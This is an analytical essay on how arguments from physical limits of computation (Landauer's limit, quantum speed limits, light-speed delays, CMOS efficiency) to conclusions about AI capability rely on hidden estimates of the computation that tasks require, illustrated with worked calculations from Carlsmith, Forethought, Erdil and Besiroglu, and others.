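# Hidden empirical premises in arguments from physical limits to AI capability

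## Physical limits on computation and what they are used to argue

A physical limit on computation is a bound that the laws of physics place on any computer, whatever it is made of. Such limits set the minimum heat a computer must release when it discards information, the maximum number of steps it can take per second on a given amount of energy, and the minimum time one part of it needs to affect another. Physicists worked out most of these limits for computers in general between the 1960s and about 2000. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used them to argue about how far AI can go. Some argue that physics leaves room for machines far more able than people, while others argue that physics will cap AI, and a few of the latter think the cap is close.

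The usual unit in this dispute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. The funder Open Philanthropy used that unit in a report on how powerful a computer must be to match the brain. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Capability, by contrast, means which tasks a system can do, how well and how fast. An engineer can read a chip's FLOP/s off its specification sheet, but she can't learn from the sheet whether the chip will run a program that proves theorems or one that prints the same letter forever.

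### Three limits

Erasing information costs energy. Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the least heat that the erasure of one bit can release:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

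The argument for it, as Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, tells it, is short. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasure seems to do exactly that, since it sets a bit to 0 whether the bit held 0 or 1. The difference between the two cases must therefore survive somewhere. If it does not go into another bit, it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, and at temperature T that means kT ln 2 of heat. (Logic steps that destroy no information escape the charge in principle.)

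Experimenters have since measured this heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring wells. As they slowed the erasure, the heat it released levelled off at Landauer's value. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the principle on tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews several such tests, including one on a single atom, and treats them as further support for a principle that statistical physics already implies.

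Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state perfectly distinguishable from its present one. A quantum state is a sum of components, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system arrives at a distinguishable state only when the components have drifted so far out of step that their contributions cancel, and components of low energy drift slowly. For a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy, they proved that the time is at least

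t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this rate. One that runs through a long series of new states manages half of it, or about 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule.

Lloyd applied the faster rate to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all of its mass counts as energy, E = mc² gives it about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates does not raise this limit, because each gate then runs proportionately slower. The computer's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors could take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atomic nucleus might reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Lloyd warned that there is "no guarantee that these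 limits will ever be attained."

The theorem limits the rate of changes between distinguishable states, which need not be the rate of operations in a computation. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, say only that such a change "can be taken as the elementary step of a computational process". Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a computation whose steps are not such changes. The register that counts the steps is a broad wave, spread over about as many steps as the computation has, with idle steps added at both ends. While the wave travels from the idle steps at the start to those at the end, the machine carries out every logic gate in between, but it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many gates there are. The ratio of steps per second to energy therefore grows without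 bound. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed. A limit needs further physics, such as a bound on how densely information can sit in space and how fast it can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) makes the same point. Lloyd's figure is still a good guide to scale, but it is a strict bound only on distinguishable changes, unless those extra assumptions are added to extend it to computation.

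The speed of light, c, is the easiest of the three to state. No signal travels faster than 3.0 × 10⁸ metres per second, so a message needs at least

t = 2R/c

to cross a computer of radius R. For Lloyd's machine, ten centimetres across, that is a third of a nanosecond. It sounds like nothing, but each bit in the machine could flip several billion times while the message was on its way, so the parts would have to do most of their work without hearing from one another. A smaller machine waits less, until at the extreme of compression it becomes a black hole. In a later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), Lloyd put the limits on energy, memory and signal speed together and found that all the matter in the universe could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since its beginning.

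### Why people who distrust analogies turn to physics

An analogical argument infers that two things that are alike in some respects will also be alike in another. One such argument is that computer chips improved exponentially for half a century and AI is also a digital technology, so AI will go on improving exponentially. Another is that supersonic airliners worked but their development stalled, and AI is expensive in the same way, so AI will stall too. These arguments depend on whether the similarities are the ones that matter, and people seldom agree about that. Someone who compares AI to electricity and someone who compares it to Concorde have little common ground for debate, since the choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion.

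Physical limits seem more dependable than trends such as Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature," and a trend of that sort can stop at any time. Lloyd asked how anyone can know the limits of technologies that nobody has invented yet, and answered that a great deal follows "simply from knowledge of" the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant. According to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, Lloyd added that the upper limit on speed would apply equally to vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks.

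Dan Roberts, a physicist and AI researcher, extends this idea to AI in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. Roberts first compares a neural network with a gas, in which simple large-scale behaviour emerges from a vast number of particles, but then says that "this is just an analogy to physics." Roberts sees a firmer connection in the fact that AI programs run on chips, which take up space, draw power and give off heat, so "all purported superintelligences are ultimately subject to the physical limits of computation." This is one of the clearest statements of the idea that physical bounds apply to AI without any analogy, and it is right as far as it goes, because a data centre is a physical system.

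Physical limits on computation establish that AI has limits of some kind, but people who appeal to them usually want to say where AI's limits lie compared with human abilities.

### Room above people, or a ceiling over machines

An early version of the optimistic reading (optimistic about what machines could do, not about what they would do to us) is Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, from 2011. It says human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but an accident of evolution, owed to things like slow neurons and the width of the birth canal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, lists "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities" as a key point. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the worry that AI will run short of electricity.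 There, *But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?* answers that people run on about 100 watts, which is "proof that there's no fundamental obstacle" to a general intelligence as frugal as a large light bulb. This is an existence proof, in which a system that does a task shows that the resources it uses are enough. It is a strong form of argument, and it takes its number from people, without using Landauer's formula.

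*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is the most complete attempt to quantify how much further AI could progress within physical limits. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, presents it as a rough research note. It sets aside human constraints such as regulation because physical limits "are easier to analyse." It estimates that effective compute, which is computation weighted by how efficiently the software uses it, could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth, or 32 with all the light of the Sun.

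Those totals have three parts. Better chips contribute about 6 orders of magnitude, the gap between today's level of about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and what Landauer's limit would allow if each FLOP erased around ten bits. More chips, and more energy to run them, contribute 5 on Earth and 14 with the whole Sun. Better software contributes 12, just over half of the Earth-based total, and that number doesn't come from any law of physics. Forethought gets it by comparing the computation needed to train a future language model with an estimate of what a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, and then judging how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner.

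Roberts, by contrast, complains that extreme scenarios dwell on "what is logically possible rather than what is physically possible." If someone kept adding GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to a single computer, its mass would grow in proportion to their number but its radius only as the cube root. At around 10³⁷ GPUs, it would collapse into a black hole. By his count, GPT-4 needed about 10⁴. Roberts acknowledges that this limit may exclude little, and asks whether any of the powers people imagine for AI would be impossible with 10³⁶ GPUs but possible with 10³⁷. He finds it unclear that the limit would stop an AI from holding all human knowledge or doing science, and says he does not know whether it would stop one from making artificial life or simulating a person so well that the person could not tell. Physical limits do count against an AI that can do literally anything, but he expects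 that they will probably not matter in practice to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, puts the ceiling much lower. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers, known for methods that make AI models less expensive to run, objects that others discuss it "like philosophical thought experiments" and forget that "computation is physical." A chip has to bring data to the place where it does the arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes much more efficient but moving data does not keep pace, so memory takes up more and more of the chip. This part of the argument is physics, or engineering close to it, but Dettmers supports the claim that digital computers are near their limit with two other arguments. He argues that human brains have already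 reached a physical boundary, since a pregnant woman could not get enough energy to feed a larger one, and that GPUs stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. A week later, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presented a reply by Dan Fu, who works on chip software for the company. Fu argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together more effectively could bring another tenfold gain in performance. Both men appeal to hardware, but they disagree about how much more useful work it can do.

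In a similar, older exchange, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons why AI might never improve itself in a runaway fashion, one of which was "There are many fundamental limits within the universe". Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepted that the limits exist but replied that they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice". Neither remark comes with an estimate of how much intelligence a given limit would permit, and without one we cannot tell who is right.

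*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) does supply an estimate, and draws a conclusion from it for each camp. It concludes that physical law does not rule out an ordinary device that computes as much as a human brain, but that performance far beyond the human level on conventional digital computers would take a large amount of energy. Both conclusions use Landauer's limit and the figure that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts. Without the brain figure, the calculation would still show how much computation a joule allows, but not how that compares with human performance. Does any argument from physics reach a conclusion about capability without relying on facts about brains, machines or history?

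## The premise that links a limit to a capability

Written out in full, an argument from a physical limit to a conclusion about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Physics allows a computer with a given amount of energy, matter and time at most N operations.
2. Task T needs R operations.
3. Therefore T is possible, if R is smaller than N, or impossible, if R is larger.

The first premise comes from physics, for example from Landauer's limit. The second, the linking premise, turns a quantity of energy, operations or time into a claim about what a machine can do. It usually contains an estimate of how much computation a task needs, called a requirement estimate. Writers often leave the linking premise unstated, so the argument seems to go straight from physics to capability.

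R cannot be derived from the physical law. Landauer's formula contains a temperature and Boltzmann's constant, and the Margolus–Levitin bound contains an energy and Planck's constant. Neither has a term for the task. Mathematicians have proved how many steps certain tasks need, but those proofs don't depend on the values of physical constants.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried something close to deriving R from a law of physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts. On that power, Landauer's limit would allow an ideal computer about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit, and about 10²¹ if each erased eight. These figures don't establish an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain need not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a computer can carry out arbitrarily complicated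 computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still expects the requirement to lie below these figures, mostly because of what experts told him about the brain and because other methods gave lower numbers. In Open Philanthropy's published summary, he says that this does not look like "a case of a physical limit imposing a clean upper bound."

R also depends on what the task includes. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. "The computation needed to recognise a picture" could mean either figure, and they differ by a factor of a billion. Neither figure covers memory or the speed at which data reaches the arithmetic units, and a machine without enough of both will leave much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

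### Four kinds of conclusion

To argue that a task is possible, one needs to identify an amount of computation known to be enough for it. If that amount is below N, the limit does not rule out the task. But N is only a maximum. Engineers still have to build a machine that can perform the sufficient amount, and someone has to write or train the software.

An argument that a task is impossible depends on the necessary amount of computation, which is the least that any program would need to do the task, including programs nobody has thought of yet. This amount is much harder to establish. Roberts, for instance, could not confidently name a task that would need more computation than his black-hole limit allows.

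Some arguments conclude that machines will think faster than people by a specific factor. We can use physics and engineering to work out how long a step takes, but the conclusion also depends on the number of steps per thought. Suppose a machine takes each step a million times faster than a brain does. If it needs a thousand times as many sequential steps per thought, it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, but if it needs ten million times as many, it thinks ten times slower.

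Other arguments concern headroom, the gap between what present systems achieve and what a limit allows. They draw conclusions about how far capability would rise as computation grows, so they need a curve relating the two, not just a single estimate of required computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, separates the question of how much compute will be available at what time, which it describes as fairly tractable, from the question of how that compute will translate into capabilities, which it calls "hard to answer".

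The forecast by Genewein and colleagues shows how much depends on the relationship between compute and capability. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the product down to ten. Ten years of that would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion. If capability grew in proportion, it would also rise ten-billion-fold. If each further gain of the same size took ten times as much compute, the decade would bring ten such gains. They conclude that capability could grow linearly, exponentially or "anything in-between". Scaling laws, which researchers fit to existing AI models, describe part of this relationship over the range that developers have tried.

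Forethought's estimate that effective compute could grow by 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth also depends on a premise about how capability scales with compute. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it would rise 10²³-fold, but if it rises by one step with each tenfold increase in compute, it would rise by 23 steps whose size nobody has specified.

### Counting the bricks in a bridge

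People use the word "needs" for both sufficient and necessary computation, which makes the difference easy to miss. Carlsmith illustrates it in the Open Philanthropy summary. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You count the bricks in the one bridge that already crosses it and find 100,000. You now know that 100,000 is enough, so the minimum is no higher than that. But you don't know how much lower it could be, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of how efficient a bridge can be.

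Brains are not made of chips, so you first have to work out how much computation on chips would do the same job. Carlsmith's conclusions are therefore mostly about what would be enough. He finds it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would suffice to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing less would do.

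An existence proof, like the argument that people run on about 100 watts, can support the claim that something is possible with a given amount of resources, but not that it is impossible with less. Someone with 90,000 bricks who gives up on building a bridge because an old one used more has made a mistake, since another design might need only 50,000. To treat the brain's resource use as a lower bound, one would have to show that no other way of doing the same tasks uses less. Carlsmith says his methods don't directly show the minimum, because the most efficient ways of performing a task need not resemble the brain's.

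A single working program is enough to show that an amount of computation suffices, but showing that the amount is necessary requires ruling out every possible program that uses less. This asymmetry has nothing to do with physics, and it favours optimists about machine capability.

### An explicit premise with no number in it

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, write the linking premise into an equation, which few others do. They ask whether an AI that improves itself could reach infinite capability in a finite time, which is roughly what they mean by a singularity, and when physics would rule that out. Their ceiling on the rate of improvement is

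dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × σ × P / (kT ln 2)

where I is capability, P is the power that a data centre can put to use in computing and T is its temperature. The fraction P/(kT ln 2) is Landauer's limit again: it is the largest number of bits that the data centre can erase per second. The factor Φ(I) describes how improvement gets easier or harder as capability grows. Finally, σ is the most capability that a system can gain per erased bit. The physics ends at the erased bits, and everything after that depends on σ and Φ.

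A numerical example shows how much the ceiling depends on them. A data centre with a gigawatt of usable power at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. The paper measures capability by a system's error on a fixed set of benchmarks, relative to the lowest error possible, and each unit of improvement reduces this ratio by a factor of about 2.7. If Φ is 1 and σ is 10⁻³⁰ units per bit, the ceiling allows one unit of improvement every three seconds. If σ is instead 10⁻⁴⁰, one unit takes at least nine hundred years. Both values of σ are arbitrary, but Landauer's limit provides no basis for choosing between them.

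Jafari and colleagues give no value for σ and no way to estimate it. They explain in detail how to measure the power, cooling and electrical losses, and their formula for the error in the ceiling adds up the relative errors in five such quantities. σ is not one of the five, although a tenfold error in σ moves the ceiling tenfold. They propose to fit Φ to data by dividing the observed improvement by the other factors in the ceiling. But σ is one of those factors, so if σ is ten times too large, the fitted Φ is ten times too small and the product stays the same. The fit then describes how fast AI has improved so far, which is useful to know but isn't a limit set by physics.

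One of the paper's theorems does hold without a specific value for σ. It shows that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if power and σ are finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to capability. Capability could still grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on σ, and the condition on Φ is itself a claim about how AI improves. More simply, capability has a maximum on the paper's scale, even with unlimited energy, because a system's error cannot fall below the lowest possible error.

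### Efficiency measures that rest on conventions

Two papers from 2026 approach the problem by defining a ratio between intelligence and energy. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, divides the power that a system uses by its intelligence score, which is a weighted sum of its results on a chosen set of tasks. Landauer's limit then gives a minimum for the ratio:

F × n × kT ln 2 / (τ × I)

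Here n is the number of irreversible bit operations that the system performs on the tasks, F is an overhead factor for its hardware, τ is the time the system takes and I is the score. The term kT ln 2 comes from physics, but someone has to obtain n by examining a particular system, and the score depends on the choice of tasks and their weights.

Perrier also proves a result about how much n can vary between systems with the same score. In an idealised model where solving a class of problems amounts to searching for a program that captures its structure, each bit of information a machine already has about that structure can at most halve the work, apart from a constant factor. Ten bits could therefore reduce the work about a thousandfold. In this model, the number of operations a task takes depends on what the machine has built in.

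Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use two measures, both in bits per joule of energy used. The first counts the new bits a system stores about the structure of its environment, and the second counts the bits of control it has over its later observations. They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and give a checklist of conventions that anyone reporting them should state, including which energy flows count and how long an episode lasts.

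The worked example compares two language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, which were trained on the same text. The larger one predicts a test text better and so can encode it in about 0.45 fewer bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). Over a billion tokens this saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, and training the larger model took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the extra training yielded about 0.1 bits per joule. Landauer's limit corresponds to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude higher, but the size of this apparent headroom depends on the choice to count a billion tokens. Over a trillion tokens, the same two models would yield 100 bits per joule.

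Even the Landauer figure depends on a convention about what to count. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with a supply of blank memory can copy information into it while releasing almost no heat, so its bits per joule have no upper limit. Counting the energy used to blank the memory restores the limit. They acknowledge this, and their measures should be useful for comparing systems under the same conventions. But the measures can't be used to determine how capable a machine with a given supply of energy would be.

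### How many virtual workers could sunlight support?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make an argument from physical limits with a requirement estimate in plain view, so one can change it and see what happens. They are answering the objection that such limits will stop AI from making the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. As far as fundamental limits go, they write, computers on Earth could feasibly perform 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year. They take about 10²³ FLOP a year as the cost of running a human brain, a figure they draw from Carlsmith, and divide:

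10⁴⁰ / 10²³ = 10¹⁷ virtual workers

That is about twelve million for every person alive.

The paper does not derive the figure of 10⁴⁰ FLOP. It elsewhere puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. To get 10⁴⁰ FLOP from a year's sunlight, computers would have to use all of it and perform about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. That is about 700 times the 10¹³ that Forethought gives for today's chips, and about 5,000 times less than Landauer's limit would allow if each FLOP erased ten bits. The figure is therefore compatible with the limit, but it is a guess about future engineering and does not follow from the limit.

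The other number, 10²³ FLOP a year, is the R of this argument. It works out at about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible as an amount that would be enough, and thinks it unlikely that the requirement exceeds 10²¹. Redoing the division with those values gives:

| Computation per brain (FLOP/s) | Virtual workers | Workers per person alive |
|---|---|---|
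| 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 billion |
| 3 × 10¹⁵ (original figure) | 10¹⁷ | 12 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 400,000 |
| 10²¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 40 |

The number of virtual workers varies by eight orders of magnitude, so the headline figure of 10¹⁷ isn't very informative. But even in the last row, there are about forty times as many virtual workers as people. The two numbers would be equal only if a brain needed about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The claim that physical limits allow more workers than today's population therefore holds across the whole range. It is also closer to what Erdil and Besiroglu need, since they only want to show that physical limits won't stop growth early on.

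They also offer a more cautious version. If every virtual worker used as much energy as the average person does now, they say, there would still be room for a population 3 to 4 orders of magnitude larger (their figures for sunlight and energy use imply about 3). This version bases the energy requirement on what people use today, which is a fact about the present economy, instead of on the brain.

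A factor of forty is not a very safe margin, because the 10⁴⁰ is uncertain as well. At today's chip efficiency of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, all the sunlight on Earth would power 1.4 × 10³⁷ FLOP a year. If a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, this would support about 440 million workers, far fewer than the number of people alive. Chips would have to become about eighteen times more efficient to support as many workers as there are people. If a brain needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, today's chips could already support 4 × 10¹⁴ workers.

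Another calculation in the same paper has hardly any room for error in R. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about $15,000, and a simple growth model then predicts that the economy will grow by more than 30% a year if it saves at least a fifth of its output. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth "looks unlikely with current prices" in that case, though they expect hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in about eight years. A tenfold change in R, well within Carlsmith's range, therefore reverses this conclusion, while the claim about sunlight withstands a change a hundred thousand times larger.

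In general, a conclusion is safe when its margin exceeds the uncertainty in R. The margin is the factor by which R would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If N is uncertain too, the margin has to cover both uncertainties. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on a requirement estimate that is very poor by the standards of most sciences. An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten thousand can support a conclusion with a margin of a million, but not one with a margin of ten.

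The direction of an error in R, the computation a task requires, also matters. A claim that a task is possible fails only if R is higher than the estimate, and Carlsmith at least offers a probability for that. A claim that a task is impossible fails if R is lower, and an estimate taken from the brain gives little protection against this, since nobody knows how much of the brain's computation is unnecessary. Suppose a task would exceed a physical limit by a factor of a thousand if machines needed as much computation as brains do. Without a separate argument that no program could do the task with a thousandth of that computation, we can't tell whether it is impossible.

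## From joules to useful operations

Even the number of operations that physics allows depends on an assumption. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each bit erased, so converting it to a limit on FLOP requires assuming how many bits a FLOP erases.

A computational step is logically irreversible, or an erasure, if its output doesn't determine its input. Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the 8 is an erasure, because 2 and 6 also add up to 8. Flipping a bit is reversible, because a second flip restores the old value.

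Forethought converts joules to FLOP by counting bit erasures. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in sixteen bits and puts out eight, so at least eight are erased. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results, rounds the total to ten, and gets 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

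Forethought calls the ten a ballpark figure, and it is low compared with real circuits. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith cites an estimate by Hänninen and colleagues that the most efficient digital designs erase about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. He also cites transistor counts of 3,000 for an 8-bit multiplication and more than 20,000 for a 32-bit one. In today's computers, each transistor that switches erases roughly one bit. The table divides Forethought's 3 × 10²⁰ erasures by each of these numbers.

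| Operation and way of counting | Bits erased | Operations per joule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting only the lost input | 4 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit, Forethought's guess | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4-bit multiplication, 8n² | 128 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit multiplication, 8n² | 512 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 8-bit multiplication, one per transistor | 3,000 | 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit multiplication, one per transistor | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

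For 8-bit numbers alone, the headroom over 10¹³ ranges from 4 to 6.5 orders of magnitude, although the physics is the same in every row. Precision also affects the count. Under the 8n² rule, going from 8 bits to 4 allows four times as many multiplications, but each is less precise, and Landauer's formula doesn't determine how imprecise the arithmetic can be before a program stops working.

### Computing without erasing

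Even the most generous row of the table isn't a true maximum, because a computer can compute without erasing anything. Reversible computing is the attempt to build machines that do this. If a computer adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, it can recover the other, so it has lost no information. These extra values pile up in a long calculation, so the machine copies out its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its scratch memory to blank without erasing it.

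Carlsmith interviewed several physicists for his report, including Jess Riedel of NTT Research. Riedel told him that a method of this kind, published by Charles Bennett in 1989, makes a large computation at worst two or three times slower (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, 2020).

Building reversible hardware is much harder than designing reversible logic. A V100, the data-centre GPU Carlsmith uses as an example, gives off about a billion times kT ln 2 of heat per FLOP. Almost none of that heat comes from erasure, so a V100 that stopped erasing bits would run about as hot as before. A useful reversible computer would have to eliminate almost all the other losses too. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) reports that the closest existing examples are rudimentary systems like simple oscillators. Reversible devices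 waste less energy when they run more slowly, and nobody knows whether physics limits how good that trade-off can get. Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that the idea works even in principle. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he objects that reusing the machine requires first clearing everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input, which cancels the energy saved. Riedel accepts that inputs and outputs require erasures, but says most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results than for either. Since the backward run clears the intermediate results without erasing them, Riedel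 seems to be right, at least in theory. If so, Landauer's limit constrains only machines that erase as they go. That includes every computer now on sale, but a limit on all possible AI would also have to cover machines that don't.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that the whole method of accounting is wrong. Physicists usually assume that a computer can carry out any step that erases nothing with as little waste as they like, provided it goes slowly enough. Norton (2013), in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, objects that this can't be true of parts as small as molecules, because random thermal motion knocks them about. A step that has just finished may undo itself. Something has to push it forward, and the push creates entropy. If a step creates entropy ΔS, the odds that the system is in its final state and not back in its initial one are

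P(final) / P(initial) = exp(ΔS/k)

Landauer's kT ln 2 of energy gives odds of only two to one that a step will complete rather than reverse. Odds of twenty to one take at least 3kT, and 25kT gives about 7 × 10¹⁰ to one, which is closer to what a computer needs. Every step requires this energy, whether or not it erases anything. The minimum for a computation therefore depends on how many steps the machine takes and how it is built, and can't be worked out from the program's logic.

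Norton also holds that the standard arguments for Landauer's principle are fallacious. He argues that erasure narrows the range of data a memory might hold, but the memory's physical parts can still move through as many states as before, so their entropy need not fall. In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) stand by a proof that Ladyman had published with others. According to the proof, a machine that broke the principle could be used to violate the second law of thermodynamics, a consequence few physicists would accept. Norton replied that their points about fluctuations did not refute the result on molecular steps.

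If Norton is right and each of the ten erasures in Forethought's FLOP dissipates 25kT, about 36 times kT ln 2, the maximum falls to about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, still 80,000 times today's figure. The bigger consequence is that reversible computing would no longer offer a way around the limit. On the usual view, there is no known maximum to the operations per joule of a reversible machine that runs slowly enough, but Norton's view implies a maximum lower than Landauer's.

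### What present chip technology could reach

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors represent bits by electric charge and lose most of the energy as heat whenever they switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far it could go. They split the energy of one FLOP into the cost of switching transistors and the cost of charging the wires between them:

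E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one switch, and N is the number of switches per FLOP. Each switch is also assumed to charge one wire to a voltage V. The wires have an average length L and a capacitance C per metre.

Q starts from Landauer's limit but must be higher for reliability. An energy barrier inside the transistor holds the bit in place, and if the barrier is only about kT high, thermal noise will keep pushing the bit over it. A dependable bit needs one or two orders of magnitude more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. (They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but their ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

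They base N on a real 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of these switch at any one time, so 30 is the lowest value they think possible. Their upper figure is 3,000, to allow for the circuits a chip needs to direct the work. This overhead is large in Nvidia's H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve this kind of arithmetic, it uses about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier.

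Wires have come to account for a larger share of the energy use as transistors have shrunk, because the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed in fifteen years. Lowering the voltage would save a great deal of energy, since energy use rises with the square of the voltage. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but they make so many errors at that voltage that Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts the realistic minimum. With every quantity at the middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP.

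They then drew values at random from all the ranges. The central estimate for the maximum was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, they divided the estimate by 16, assuming that the energy a multiplication uses grows with the square of the number of bits. This leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement, with an even chance that progress ends sooner. Without the conversion for precision, the figure would be about 3,400-fold.

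Forethought uses the 200-fold figure for current types of chip, so about four of its 6.5 orders of magnitude depend on other types of hardware. The 200-fold limit also leaves out reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical wiring and chips that compute inside their memory. It rests on engineers' judgements about wires and voltages as much as on thermodynamics. It may well be more useful than Landauer's limit for forecasting the next ten or twenty years, but it can't establish what AI will never be able to do.

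Energy is also not yet the main cost. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 that sold for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

### From the brain's power to FLOP/s

Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to check his other estimates of the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

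To get from there to FLOP/s, Carlsmith needs two more claims: that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. If both hold, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. In his bridge example, this is like working out how many bricks are enough from how much mortar the old bridge took, which works only if the old bridge is made of bricks.

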